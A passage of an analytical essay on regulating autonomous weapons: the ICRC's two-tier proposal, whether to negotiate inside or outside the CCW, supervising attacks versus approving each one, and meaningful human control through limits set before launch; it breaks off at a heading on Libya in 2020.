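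The ICRC's proposal would allow the ship-defence gun because it attacks missiles, its effects are well understood, and a sailor can stop it. This answers the objection that a treaty would strip law-abiding states of their air defences. Whether a weapon is used defensively doesn't affect its legality under the proposal, so an army could not make a drone that hunts people legal by using it to defend a town. Walsh's example of an autonomous weapon already in use in 2015 was a South Korean sentry robot with a mode that, by his account, shoots people who don't clearly surrender. In that mode, the robot would be illegal under the proposal even though it guards a border.

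Crewed vehicles are harder to classify, because a weapon that identifies a tank by its shape targets an object but kills the people inside. If the ban on targeting people covered every crewed vehicle, the second tier would allow little beyond attacks on missiles and empty equipment, so the ICRC probably intends a narrower reading. A treaty would have to specify which crewed vehicles, if any, the ban covers.

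Paul Scharre, an architect of the Pentagon's directive, told Defense One (2021) that many states were likely to follow the ICRC's lead, but he expected the argument to shift to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable". Anderson and Waxman's problem of small steps applies here too, since every weapon is somewhat unpredictable and the ICRC doesn't say how much is too much. Campaigners would also prohibit any autonomous weapon without meaningful human control, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), but such control is no easier to measure. The ban on targeting people is much clearer, because engineers have to tell the software what to look for, and the profile of a walking person differs from that of a missile.

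The two-tier approach is easier for states to accept than a comprehensive ban, but it protects people from being targeted by machines better than it protects rivals from accidental war. Altmann and Sauer argued for a comprehensive ban partly to prevent swarms from triggering each other's attacks. Under the ICRC's proposal, two swarms that attacked only each other's drones and launchers could be legal, with limits on scale and the supervisor's ability to intervene as the main safeguards. Supervision would not help much if the exchange lasted a few seconds.

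### Consensus or a treaty of the willing

The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel above all for preventing negotiations that year. It suggested an independent process like those that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

The landmine process began after a CCW conference in 1996 agreed only to weak limits. Canada invited states that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one outside the UN. Only governments that openly supported this goal had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could decide if they failed to reach consensus. The governments signed the treaty in December 1997. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. Norway led a similar process for cluster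 munitions after talks in the CCW failed in 2006. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that both campaigns left the CCW after one failed attempt, whereas campaigners against autonomous weapons had stayed for ten years, through two conference cycles.

Outside the CCW, supporters could write clear prohibitions without weakening them to satisfy governments that wanted none. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a German report on the 2021 conference, describes the idea that willing states could agree first and then press the others, an approach it says largely worked for anti-personnel mines. The group of willing states has also grown. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries calling for new law in 2021 and more than 120 backing treaty negotiations in 2025, although supporting negotiations is easier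 than signing the resulting treaty.

The main argument against leaving is that the great powers matter more here than they did for landmines. Anti-personnel mines harmed civilians for years after a war, and campaigners could argue that the mines had little effect on who won. Many armies expect autonomous weapons to become more useful, and want them in large part because they fear falling behind a rival. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China could not calm that fear. Those governments might also find it easier to ignore a treaty they had no part in writing.

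Campaigners have been torn over whether to seek a treaty through the CCW. At the 2021 conference, a representative of Stop Killer Robots called the CCW a dead end, but in November 2026 the group joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking the CCW for a one-year mandate to negotiate. The 2026 conference agreed only to more talks. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to be ready for a process outside the CCW.

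States also have options in between. One is the UN General Assembly, which includes nearly every government and gives none of them a veto. Another is a vote among CCW members, which is possible in theory because consensus is their tradition and the convention doesn't strictly require it. But a vote would not bind a state that refused to ratify the result, so states that had blocked an agreement could no longer stop it but could still stay out of it.

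The best route to a treaty therefore depends on which part of the problem it is meant to solve. Willing states could start a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because such a ban relies heavily on stigma and on members refusing to buy the weapons. Limits on swarms that might start a war by accident require the agreement of the governments that own the swarms, whether they negotiate in the CCW or directly with one another. Waiting for agreement on swarms before seeking the ban would give the most reluctant governments control over both.

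### If the likeliest users stay out

The hardest objection to answer is that the states most likely to use autonomous weapons against people would never join a treaty. Gubrud himself thought it unclear whether Russia and China could be persuaded, though he complained that the United States wasn't trying.

The best reply is that those states would have the weapons anyway, and that without a treaty, it is likely that more states would have them, the weapons would be traded openly and their owners would face less criticism. Voluntary norms face the same objection, and Altmann and Sauer add that few states formally review their new weapons for legality and that none has to share the results. Human Rights Watch said in its *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting* (2024) that the time for codes of conduct and other voluntary measures had passed.

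The two-tier approach also limits what members lose. They would keep their missile defences, remotely piloted drones and many of their autonomous weapons used against military equipment, and would mainly give up weapons that target people without anyone approving the attack.

Under this reply, someone will still build the weapons, some leading armies may field them, and people facing the most ruthless governments get the least protection. A treaty member would also have to keep its promise when a non-member invades. If the invader's drones could find and kill soldiers after jamming had cut their radio links, the defender could not respond with the same weapon. It could still use terminal guidance, with a pilot choosing each target before losing the link, but it might lose soldiers and ground because of the restriction.

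A country with no hostile neighbour risks almost nothing by promising not to use autonomous weapons. But the countries most likely to buy them are those that expect an invasion, and they may find the promise too dangerous to make. A treaty joined mainly by safe countries would therefore keep fewer weapons out of use than you would expect from the number of signatures.

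## The view that people should supervise attacks because approving each one is too slow

Some people argue that human approval is too slow for fighting at machine speed. They fear that a defender who must approve each attack could lose to an invader who doesn't. Most of them would still keep people involved, but would move them from "in the loop," approving each attack, to "on the loop," supervising attacks.

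### Twenty-five years of the same forecast

Adams (2001), a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, argued in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* that war was moving beyond what people can see and hear. He expected new weapons to be too fast, small and numerous for people to direct a battle among them. His early examples included the Phalanx ship-defence gun. A US Senate committee had recently set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles uncrewed within 15 years. The Army fell far short, and a vehicle with a remote driver would still have had a human in the loop. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, traced such forecasts back to the 1960s and thought that reports of humanity's obsolescence in combat were exaggerated.

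John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, gave the argument its best-known form in *On Hyperwar* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2017). They built it on the OODA loop, a model of combat decisions from the 1970s (HCSS, *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, 2025). In this model, each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes the cycle faster has the advantage. Allen and Husain predicted a "hyperwar" in which people would be almost entirely absent from the loop, giving broad instructions while machines made thousands of individual decisions in fractions of a second.

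Two stories about a US destroyer illustrate the idea. In the first, set in January 2018, a swarm of autonomous weapons cripples the ship while its sailors struggle to react within seconds. In the second, set in May 2027, the captain releases autonomous defences, and the ship survives with damage and casualties. The captain concludes that nearly every step that needed a person put the ship at risk. But the first ship also suffers a cyberattack that corrupts its sensors and locks its defences, so it's hard to tell how much the sailors' slowness mattered. And the captain in the second story still decides, within seconds, to release the defences against that specific attack. The stories support automatic defences that a person switches on, which is a much smaller change than removing human decisions from war.

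*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) reported that some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) also expected human minds to fall behind the pace of combat, a point they called a battlefield "singularity". Commanders would then keep ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Kania thought the PLA might be readier than the US military to take people out of the loop. But PLA commanders dislike delegating decisions to subordinates, and she thought they could be just as reluctant to delegate them to software.

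Kania was describing early speculation, prompted more by a computer's victories at the board game Go than by any war. Those victories showed that software could plan well, but they didn't test whether people were too slow, since professional Go players have hours to think. Eight years later, Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, still judged it impossible to measure accurately how far the PLA had built AI into its forces.

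American officials still worry about it. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) quotes a 2018 warning from the Congressional Research Service that enemy weapons could make any human role in the loop "impractical" and compel the United States to build fully autonomous weapons. In 2023, the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of drones. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) expected the programme to bring such choices closer. By April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Congress that the military would soon have a command dedicated to autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

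Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the clearest official statement of the speed argument. He explained on a podcast why the Pentagon needed AI for Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence, by imagining having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile (WTOP News, *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic*, 2026). In September 2026, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that senior military leaders also saw a key role for AI in the system's command and control.

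### Too little time, too many attacks, or no link

These writers and officials tend to conflate three problems. A person may have too little time to approve an attack, may face too many attacks at once, or may lose the radio link to the weapon. Allen and Husain mention all three in one article, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

Even a person with nothing else to do can have too little time to decide. The crew can't use all of Michael's 90 seconds for the decision. If the sensors need 20 seconds to confirm the missile's path and the interceptor needs 60 seconds to reach it, the crew has 10 seconds left. Extra staff wouldn't help, because ten people don't decide faster than one. Earlier detection would help, as would deciding beforehand to fire at anything on such a path. Michael also said that an operator might be unable to tell by eye what the target was, which is a separate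 problem that more time wouldn't necessarily solve.

Large numbers of targets are easier to deal with. Ukraine's Avengers software, which searches video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, or one every 50 seconds, day and night. A single analyst could not check them properly, but ten on duty at a time would have more than eight minutes for each. An army short of analysts could rank the targets and ignore the least important ones. More staff and better sorting don't help when the targets all arrive in the same minute, as in a mass drone attack, because the crew then also has too little time.

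When jamming or terrain cuts the link to a drone, its crew can't approve or supervise an attack, no matter how much time they have. Supervisors need the link both to see what the drone is doing and to order it to stop.

Designers therefore have to settle in advance what a drone does when its link fails. It can break off the attack, which keeps people in control but lets the enemy stop any attack by jamming the link. If the pilot has already chosen a target, the drone can continue towards it by terminal guidance. Or it can go on choosing targets by itself. Klare describes drones set to fire at their own discretion if they lose contact. An army that uses this setting can truthfully call its drones supervised, but the enemy can end that supervision by jamming the link.

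Some drones avoid jamming by unspooling a fibre-optic cable behind them, although the cable limits how far they can fly. Jamming is a reason to want other drones to work without supervision. Anyone who defends autonomous weapons for that reason can't offer a supervisor as the safeguard, and has to trust whatever limits people set before launch.

### Four ways to supervise an attack

Armies can put a person on the loop in several ways, and they leave that person with very different amounts of control.

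| Design | What the person has decided in advance | What the person sees | What the person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode with a stop button | When to switch the mode on and what counts as a threat | Radar tracks and the weapon's status | Further shots, but not usually one already in the air |
| Attack unless a person vetoes it in time | The target profile and the length of the countdown | Each proposed target while the countdown runs | That attack, until the countdown ends |
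| Approval of a group or an area | Which group, or which area, hours and type of target | The group or area before launch; later targets only if the weapon sends pictures | The remaining attacks, if the weapon has a working link and an abort command |
| One operator directing a swarm by tasks | The tasks, the area, the permitted targets and the number of drones | A map of the drones and their progress | A task or the whole swarm, but seldom a single attack in time |

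Before switching on automatic mode, a ship's crew judges whether the danger justifies it. Software then compares each radar track with preset criteria, such as speed, height and heading, and fires at those that match. A sailor watches the screen and presses stop if a track looks wrong. The sailor has only seconds to notice a mistake and may miss it, so safety depends heavily on the decision to turn the mode on. Using it for ten minutes during a missile attack is much less risky than leaving it on for a month in a busy strait.

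A countdown before each attack lets the supervisor examine every target only if they can keep up. Suppose software proposes 12 attacks a minute and the supervisor needs ten seconds to check each one. The supervisor checks six, and the other six go ahead unexamined. If each attack needed approval instead, those six would have to wait, and the chance to attack could pass. Losing that chance is worse than attacking unchecked if the target is a missile about to hit a ship, but better if it might be a farmer's truck.

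Approving a group of targets and approving an area are often mentioned together, but they differ in who selects the target. An officer who approves an attack on a particular tank column has selected it, while one who approves attacks on any tank in a valley until nightfall leaves the selection to the software. If a tractor enters the valley an hour later and the software mistakes it for a tank, the officer can save the driver only by seeing the pictures in time and calling off the attack. An officer who lacks either the pictures or a way to call off the attack can't intervene once the weapon is on its way.

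The operator of a swarm might tell it to search a valley for air-defence radars, attack up to three of them and keep two drones in reserve. The software divides up the work and reassigns it when the enemy shoots drones down. Allen and Husain expected swarms to adapt like this, and Kania found a Chinese patent for a system that lets one person control several drones. The operator mainly follows the progress of the plan. If twenty drones were spread over several kilometres, the operator could quickly order them all home but would struggle to notice one diving at the wrong vehicle.

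### Air defence as the precedent

Supporters of supervision can point out that armed forces have worked this way for decades. Klare says operators are always present to take over when the Phalanx fires automatically. Aegis, the US Navy's system for coordinating a warship's radars and missiles, and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence system, can also engage targets automatically under a crew's supervision. Kania says air defence and ship-borne missile defence already rely on a high degree of automation.

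Armies automated these weapons for speed, but the weapons suit supervision for other reasons. They defend a ship or a fixed site, so the crew is usually close by and an enemy can't easily jam the signal to stop firing. The crew can also find out which friendly aircraft and airliners should be in the area, and few civilian objects fly low and fast straight at a warship. Most of the threats are missiles and drones, so shooting down one that would have missed wastes ammunition but doesn't kill a pilot. Mistakes about crewed aircraft are more dangerous, as the destruction of the Iranian airliner in 1988 showed.

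Michael relied on the same features. He called an automatic shot at a missile in space low-risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". His other example, a laser that shoots down drones over a base while soldiers sleep, is also close to existing practice. So is Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor drone that destroys Russian drones without a person approving each interception. Unlike a gun mounted on a ship, an Octopus needs a communications link for a person to supervise it in flight, but its targets are uncrewed and Ukraine has closed its airspace to airliners.

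Attacks on the ground lack most of these advantages. A supply truck usually isn't about to hit anyone, so a crew that waits a minute may lose the target but probably not their lives. The truck also has people in it. Klare points out that in many recent wars, fighters have armed ordinary pickup trucks and covered them with tarpaulins, making them almost indistinguishable from civilian vehicles. The drone may also be many kilometres from its supervisor, above a road that nobody has cleared of civilians. It searches for targets, whereas the Phalanx waits for an attacker to approach.

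In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement in ground combat, starting from a 27-hour firefight his US Army Ranger platoon fought in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2009. In a battle that long, soldiers sometimes have to shoot at once, but they also have long stretches in which to find out who is on the next ridge. Ramos acknowledges in his title that soldiers sometimes judge wrongly.

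Some ground targets fall in between. A rocket launcher about to fire on a town leaves little time and threatens many lives, so the case for responding fast is as strong as it is for a missile. But the launcher has a crew and may be parked between houses. A supervisor would have to judge the danger to residents in the same few seconds, while a sailor shooting at a missile over open sea rarely has to consider bystanders.

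### The lives of the defenders

The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine argues that in a mass drone attack, more soldiers and civilians may die if a person has to approve every interception than if a supervised system fires within fractions of a second. It gives no casualty figures, but the reasoning holds whenever drones arrive faster than a crew can approve shots at them. Michael asked who could oppose a laser that protects sleeping soldiers, and it's hard to think of a good reason to. If one drone in ten gets through and kills people because someone was confirming that the other nine were drones, the check has led to deaths and achieved very little.

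The argument is weaker as a case for attacking without approval. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and that Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, wants to remove operators from the battlefield. But the near-term goal is for operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect them while keeping a human in the loop. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while soldiers stayed safe by controlling them from a distance.

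Ukraine's ultimate goal is full autonomy for its drones. Jamming is a good military reason to want this, because an operator who loses the link to a drone can't use it to attack or to defend anyone. But that operator can't supervise the drone either, so protecting soldiers this way means giving up supervision as well as the approval of each attack.

### From supervision to no control

Critics of military AI agree that people are struggling to keep up. At a hearing in Washington, they warned that AI targeting might move faster than humans could authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Allen and Husain treat the same gap as a reason to hand more decisions to machines. An army could instead slow its targeting enough for people to check it, although that could disadvantage it against a faster enemy.

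Klare worries that competition will steadily shrink human oversight. An army might begin with one supervisor for each drone and 30 seconds to veto each attack. To keep up with a rival, it cuts the time to five seconds. Then it runs short of staff and gives each supervisor twenty drones. When the enemy starts jamming, it lets the drones operate without a link to their supervisors. By then the supervisors can stop very few attacks, even though the army never decided to abolish supervision.

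Approval can decay in much the same way. *Human vs. Machine* warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" recommendations they can no longer evaluate properly, so an army that formally requires human approval for each attack doesn't necessarily have more control than one that openly relies on supervision. The paper suggests that admitting where people can't keep pace may sometimes be the more ethical choice. This is reasonable where the machine's mistakes do little harm, but where they kill civilians, admitting that people can't keep pace could be a reason to attack fewer targets.

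Supporters of supervision have tried to limit where they would use it. *Human vs. Machine* would reserve approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and use supervised weapons for fast defence against large numbers of threats. It would also require the army to state, for each type of mission, what role people have in the loop, why, and what risks it accepts. Michael said the Pentagon was developing procedures that match the level of autonomy to the risk. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, also wants to keep a human on the loop and thinks the reasons go beyond moral preference.

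Fear of a faster rival could push an army past those limits. The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed* argues for removing the human check only from a specific class of decisions, where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive. It warns that an adversary who lets machines complete the whole decision loop will run at machine speed, while a person at the "decide" step slows everyone else down. This is no reason to remove a sailor with a stop button, who doesn't slow the gun down. But a veto countdown does slow a weapon down, and supervisors and radio links cost money and can fail, so an army that cares only about matching its rival has a reason to give up all of them.

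To keep them, it needs to believe that some mistakes are bad enough to justify being slower. That is easy to believe about ground attacks near civilians, but the same belief is also a good reason to have a person approve each attack.

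## The view that control comes from limiting what the weapon may do

Even when nobody can approve or stop an attack, somebody has already chosen the weapon, the place, the time and the kind of target. Some writers think these earlier choices can amount to control if they are narrow enough. On this view, a soldier doesn't always need to approve each shot, or even watch it, but does need what is usually called meaningful human control.

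### From a campaign phrase to two conditions

Article 36, a British group named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, was among the first to use the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2011, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the software properly applied the law of war. Ministers meanwhile promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. In a paper on this policy, Article 36 (2013) complained that the government hadn't explained what this control involved, and asked it to commit to meaningful human control "over individual attacks".

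The group set out minimum requirements. The people planning an attack must know about the target area, why a particular object has been proposed as a target, and what the weapon will do there. An operator must start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible must answer for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later added that control has to be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

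Article 36 did not think setting some limits in advance was enough. Someone always sets a weapon's mission, so a rule that required only some limits would prohibit nothing. A British minister came close to offering such a rule in June 2013, saying that a person was always involved in setting the parameters of automatic defences (Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013)). Control depends on how tight the limits are and whether the person setting them understands what will trigger the weapon.

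The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from an account of free will in which people are responsible for an action if they chose it through a decision process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own. They then derived two conditions for meaningful human control by treating the weapon as part of how its users decide and act.

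Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The weapon's behaviour has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If a commander wants to destroy rocket launchers but not buses, the weapon must hold its fire when what it has identified as a launcher is really a bus. A good test score doesn't prove that it will. They describe a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies well, but did so by relying on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that had learned to recognise tanks by the mud around them could pass its tests and fail in the same way.

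*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which is about AI agents in general, adds that a system can follow a person's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail the more distant ones. For example, a drone might attack the kind of radar it was meant to attack, even though the commander would have called off the strike because an ambulance had stopped beside the radar.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designed or used the weapon to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time of the crash, but we blame the driver for choosing to drink. Similarly, a commander who can't reach a drone when it strikes can be responsible for launching it.

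One person has to have both kinds of understanding. The programmers might know the weapon's weaknesses but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Then neither the programmers nor the commander meets the condition, even though none of them meant any harm.

Neither condition requires a person to approve shots. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be in control from a distance and well before the attack, whereas the philosopher Peter Asaro thinks someone must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they expected robots using the technology of 2018 to fail the first condition if they started attacks without supervision in unpredictable surroundings. They also doubted that commanders would meet the second condition just by following NATO's targeting procedures, because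 a general would have to judge so many things, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could switch the weapon off in time.

### Limits before launch

ICRC's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), written with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes three kinds of control: limits on the weapon, limits on its operating environment, and human supervision. Commanders can set the first two before launch. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the government experts negotiating in Geneva, gives a more detailed list, which includes the types of target, the duration, the area, the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself, and ways to deactivate it in time.

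A limit on target types helps keep the commander's judgement correct until the weapon strikes. A military radar is a lawful target by its nature and will still be one in an hour. A house is a lawful target only while enemy forces are using it, as SIPRI (2020) points out, so a weapon that attacks it an hour later may hit a family that has just come home. A time limit keeps the commander's information from getting too old, and restricting the weapon to a small area makes it possible to find out who is there. A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage if the software is wrong about every target. If the drone may lose its radio link, it also needs a way to shut itself down.

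Commanders can also gain control by choosing easier surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists. Its designers could improve the car, or the city could give such cars a separate lane. An army can similarly use a weapon only where there are no civilians.

The ICRC thinks the law already requires many of these limits. Since nobody intervenes after activation, commanders have to judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation. They can do this only if tight limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

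This view depends on when an attack legally begins, which lawyers dispute. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. By then, no person may be involved, so it's hard to see who would make the legal judgement. SIPRI and the ICRC say the attack begins at activation, because anyone in the area who fits the target profile is in danger from that moment. Their answer fits control by prior limits better, since it requires the legal judgement while a person can still make it.

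### One commander and two drones

A commander launches a drone that may attack only radar vehicles, inside a square 2 km on each side, for 20 minutes. The drone has no radio link. Scouts have found three enemy radar vehicles and no civilians in the square. If we count each vehicle in each minute separately, there are 60 possible strikes.

These 60 strikes are much alike, because the vehicles will remain military targets throughout. The commander can anticipate what might change. A crew might climb out and surrender next to their vehicle. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 20 km in 20 minutes, so a civilian far outside the square at launch could be driving past a radar when the drone hits it. The commander can have someone watch the roads, shorten the mission or decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

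If the drone kills a farmer anyway, investigators can ask when someone last checked that the square was empty, whether the target profile also fit a civilian machine, and whether the drone kept flying after 20 minutes. The commander would have to answer the first question, and the engineers and testers would have to help with the other two. A commander who understood the drone and its limits could answer for the decision to launch it.

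The same commander now sends a drone to attack any person in a town of 20,000 for a day. Counting the same way, there are 28.8 million possible strikes, and they differ from one another. A man with a rifle at nine o'clock may have surrendered by ten. The drone's target profile also covers nurses, children and wounded soldiers. The commander can foresee that the drone will kill civilians, but not which ones, when or how many.

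The commander can still answer for this attack, in that a court could convict them of it. If the commander wanted everyone in the town dead, the drone would meet both of the philosophers' conditions, because it would respond to the commander's reasons, however terrible, and its conduct would trace back to someone who understood it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and say that control is necessary but not sufficient for a weapon to be morally acceptable. If the commander wanted to kill only enemy fighters, the same drone in the same town would fail the first condition, because it couldn't tell who they were.

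Meaningful human control therefore can't replace rules about whom a weapon may attack. It is more useful for ruling out weapons whose users intend to obey the law but can't foresee whether an attack will break it.

Many weapons that armies want fall between these two. A drone that hunts army trucks for ten minutes on a road closed to civilians resembles the radar drone. If it hunts them for six hours on an open road, the commander knows that farmers will probably drive past and can only hope that the software recognises them.

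### What the official wordings permit

The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), American officials avoid the word "control" because they find it misleading and too restrictive. The word might suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. Supporters of prior limits don't ask for constant input either. But a commander can exercise judgement without having much power over what happens next.

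The British government's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy used a third wording, rejecting any weapon that could pick out and strike targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The campaigners quoted in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed the recognition that a limit was needed, but said the policy lacked detail.

None of these governments or campaigners would defend the drone in the town, which would violate the law of war under any wording. All of them could accept the radar drone. They disagree about weapons that fall between these two, and the table is based on a literal reading of each wording.

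| Wording | What it permits that the others might not |
|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, in the philosophers' version | The person who understands the weapon and answers for it can be a designer, with no commander or operator who does both |
| Appropriate human judgement (United States) | A commander can launch a weapon with effects that nobody can closely limit, after judging that the risk is appropriate |
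| Context-appropriate human involvement (United Kingdom) | A person can take part, for example by preparing the mission, without making the decision to attack or having power over the result |

Under Article 36's own standard, which is stricter than any of these, human control stops being meaningful if a weapon makes several attacks that each need timely consideration. The drone on the open road for six hours would fail that test. It could pass the American test if the commander and the reviewing officials thought six hours appropriate, and the British test if an officer's planning counted as involvement.

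The December 2025 draft in Geneva combined the rival terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026, the wording was "control and human judgment". In a statement to the experts, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged them to link "human" to both words, since a government might otherwise argue that software could supply the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece accepted the new word order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

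States agreed on the wording but still disagreed a good deal about what it meant. Before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia also supports human control but wants each state to choose its forms and methods, its delegate said in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. If every state can do that, a requirement of "control" may permit as much as a requirement of "involvement" would.

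### Vague words and widening limits

Critics say that meaningful human control is too vague to enforce. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun to drop the last three words of Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Without those words, the control could be over the weapon system as a whole, its functions for selecting and attacking targets, or each attack. For example, an army that can recall its drones has some control over them, even if it doesn't know what they will hit before they return.

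Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) see some value in this "constructive ambiguity" because it helped governments with different views talk to one another. But they agree that the phrase must be made more precise before it can serve as a rule. The obvious reply to the critics is to put the limits themselves into law. A court with the right records can establish whether a drone flew for 20 minutes or a day, even if it may struggle to decide whether control was meaningful.

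The December 2025 draft lists kinds of limit that states "should" use so that people can "adequately" anticipate a weapon's effects, but it sets no maximum for any of them. A state could let a weapon operate for a month across an entire province and call that adequate. Negotiators could set maximums for particular kinds of weapon. The figures would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but that alone wouldn't make them unenforceable.

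Limits can also widen during a long war. The ICRC already sees armies loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and what they attack with them. If enemy radar crews learn that the drone flies for 20 minutes, they may switch off their radars for half an hour. The commander may then extend the mission to two hours, long enough for a car 120 km away to reach the square. If the radars then move into a village, the commander has to give up either the attack or the rule about civilians.

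Land mines show that this worry is realistic. Armies used them with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, and many governments eventually moved from restricting anti-personnel mines to banning them. The ICRC cites this history in arguing for a ban on the most dangerous autonomous weapons and limits on the rest.

Written orders might slow the erosion. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which people would write before deploying an autonomous system so that they could be responsible for what it did. A directive could record who set a limit and who later relaxed it. That would make officers more careful, but an officer who is losing a battle can still sign one with looser limits. The erosion objection is hard to answer because the people who set the limits can also remove them.

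### Weapons that keep learning

Machine learning makes it harder to know what a weapon will do within its limits. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026), Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, writes that most AI systems are static, which means they learn from fixed data and then stop. A continual learning system keeps updating itself after deployment.

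Engineers can test a static system, whose rules are fixed, in known situations and tell commanders where it performs badly. Its effects can still be hard to predict because its surroundings change, but the commander at least launches the same software that the engineers tested. If a weapon keeps learning, the test results gradually stop applying to it. SIPRI reports that critics call such weapons "unpredictable by design".

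An enemy could deliberately make this worse. Areej warns that camouflage, deception and electronic warfare could distort what an adaptive weapon observes and therefore how it adapts. She imagines a weapon that misidentifies a civilian vehicle as a military target after learning from battlefield data. The commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained it and the officials who certified it could all say that it had worked differently when they last dealt with it. The philosophers' second condition fails here because nobody understood the weapon as it was when it fired.

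Limits on time and place give some protection when a weapon learns to attack the wrong targets. Suppose the radar drone learns new enemy radar signals during its flight and begins to treat a civilian weather radar as a target. Its limit on target types has failed, but it will still stop after 20 minutes and stay inside the empty square if its clock and boundary are in separate software that the learning can't change. In a crowded town, the drone could still hit many people within those limits.

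Swarms add another difficulty, because many drones reacting to one another may behave in ways that nobody designed. The ICRC says users could predict the effects of such swarms only as probabilities. It concludes that those that rely on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal. Governments that want swarms are unlikely to interpret the law this way.

A simpler remedy is to stop the weapon from learning during a mission. The army could bring the data home, retrain the software, test it again and then send out the new version. This would take time, and the enemy might change its signals again before the tests were finished. Areej would allow learning during missions but limit where and when adaptive weapons operate, monitor them continuously, and keep reliable ways to intervene or switch them off. Continuous monitoring would be of little use for a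 drone built to work without a radio link.

The December 2025 draft comes close to a freeze. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon can't "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. That wording might still allow a weapon to make many small changes that add up to a large one. Stop Killer Robots objected to a similar qualifier elsewhere in the text, which calls for legal reviews only of modifications with a significant impact. The draft that Human Rights Watch described in September 2026 sounded stricter, because only a human could change the target and mission parameters.

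Türkiye then said it understood this rule to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised, and gave navigation and self-protection as examples. Those examples are fairly harmless. But if a commander authorises attacks on "military vehicles", and the weapon keeps learning what a military vehicle looks like, it could start attacking farm trucks even though the written parameters had not changed.

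## What has been built and used so far

For decades, armies have let weapons pick out missiles and radars as targets, so forecasts that spread is unavoidable concern weapons that search for vehicles, buildings or people. Published reports describe four cases in which such a weapon may have attacked, one in Libya and three in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The cases differ widely in how well outsiders can tell who was in control.

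### Libya, 2020

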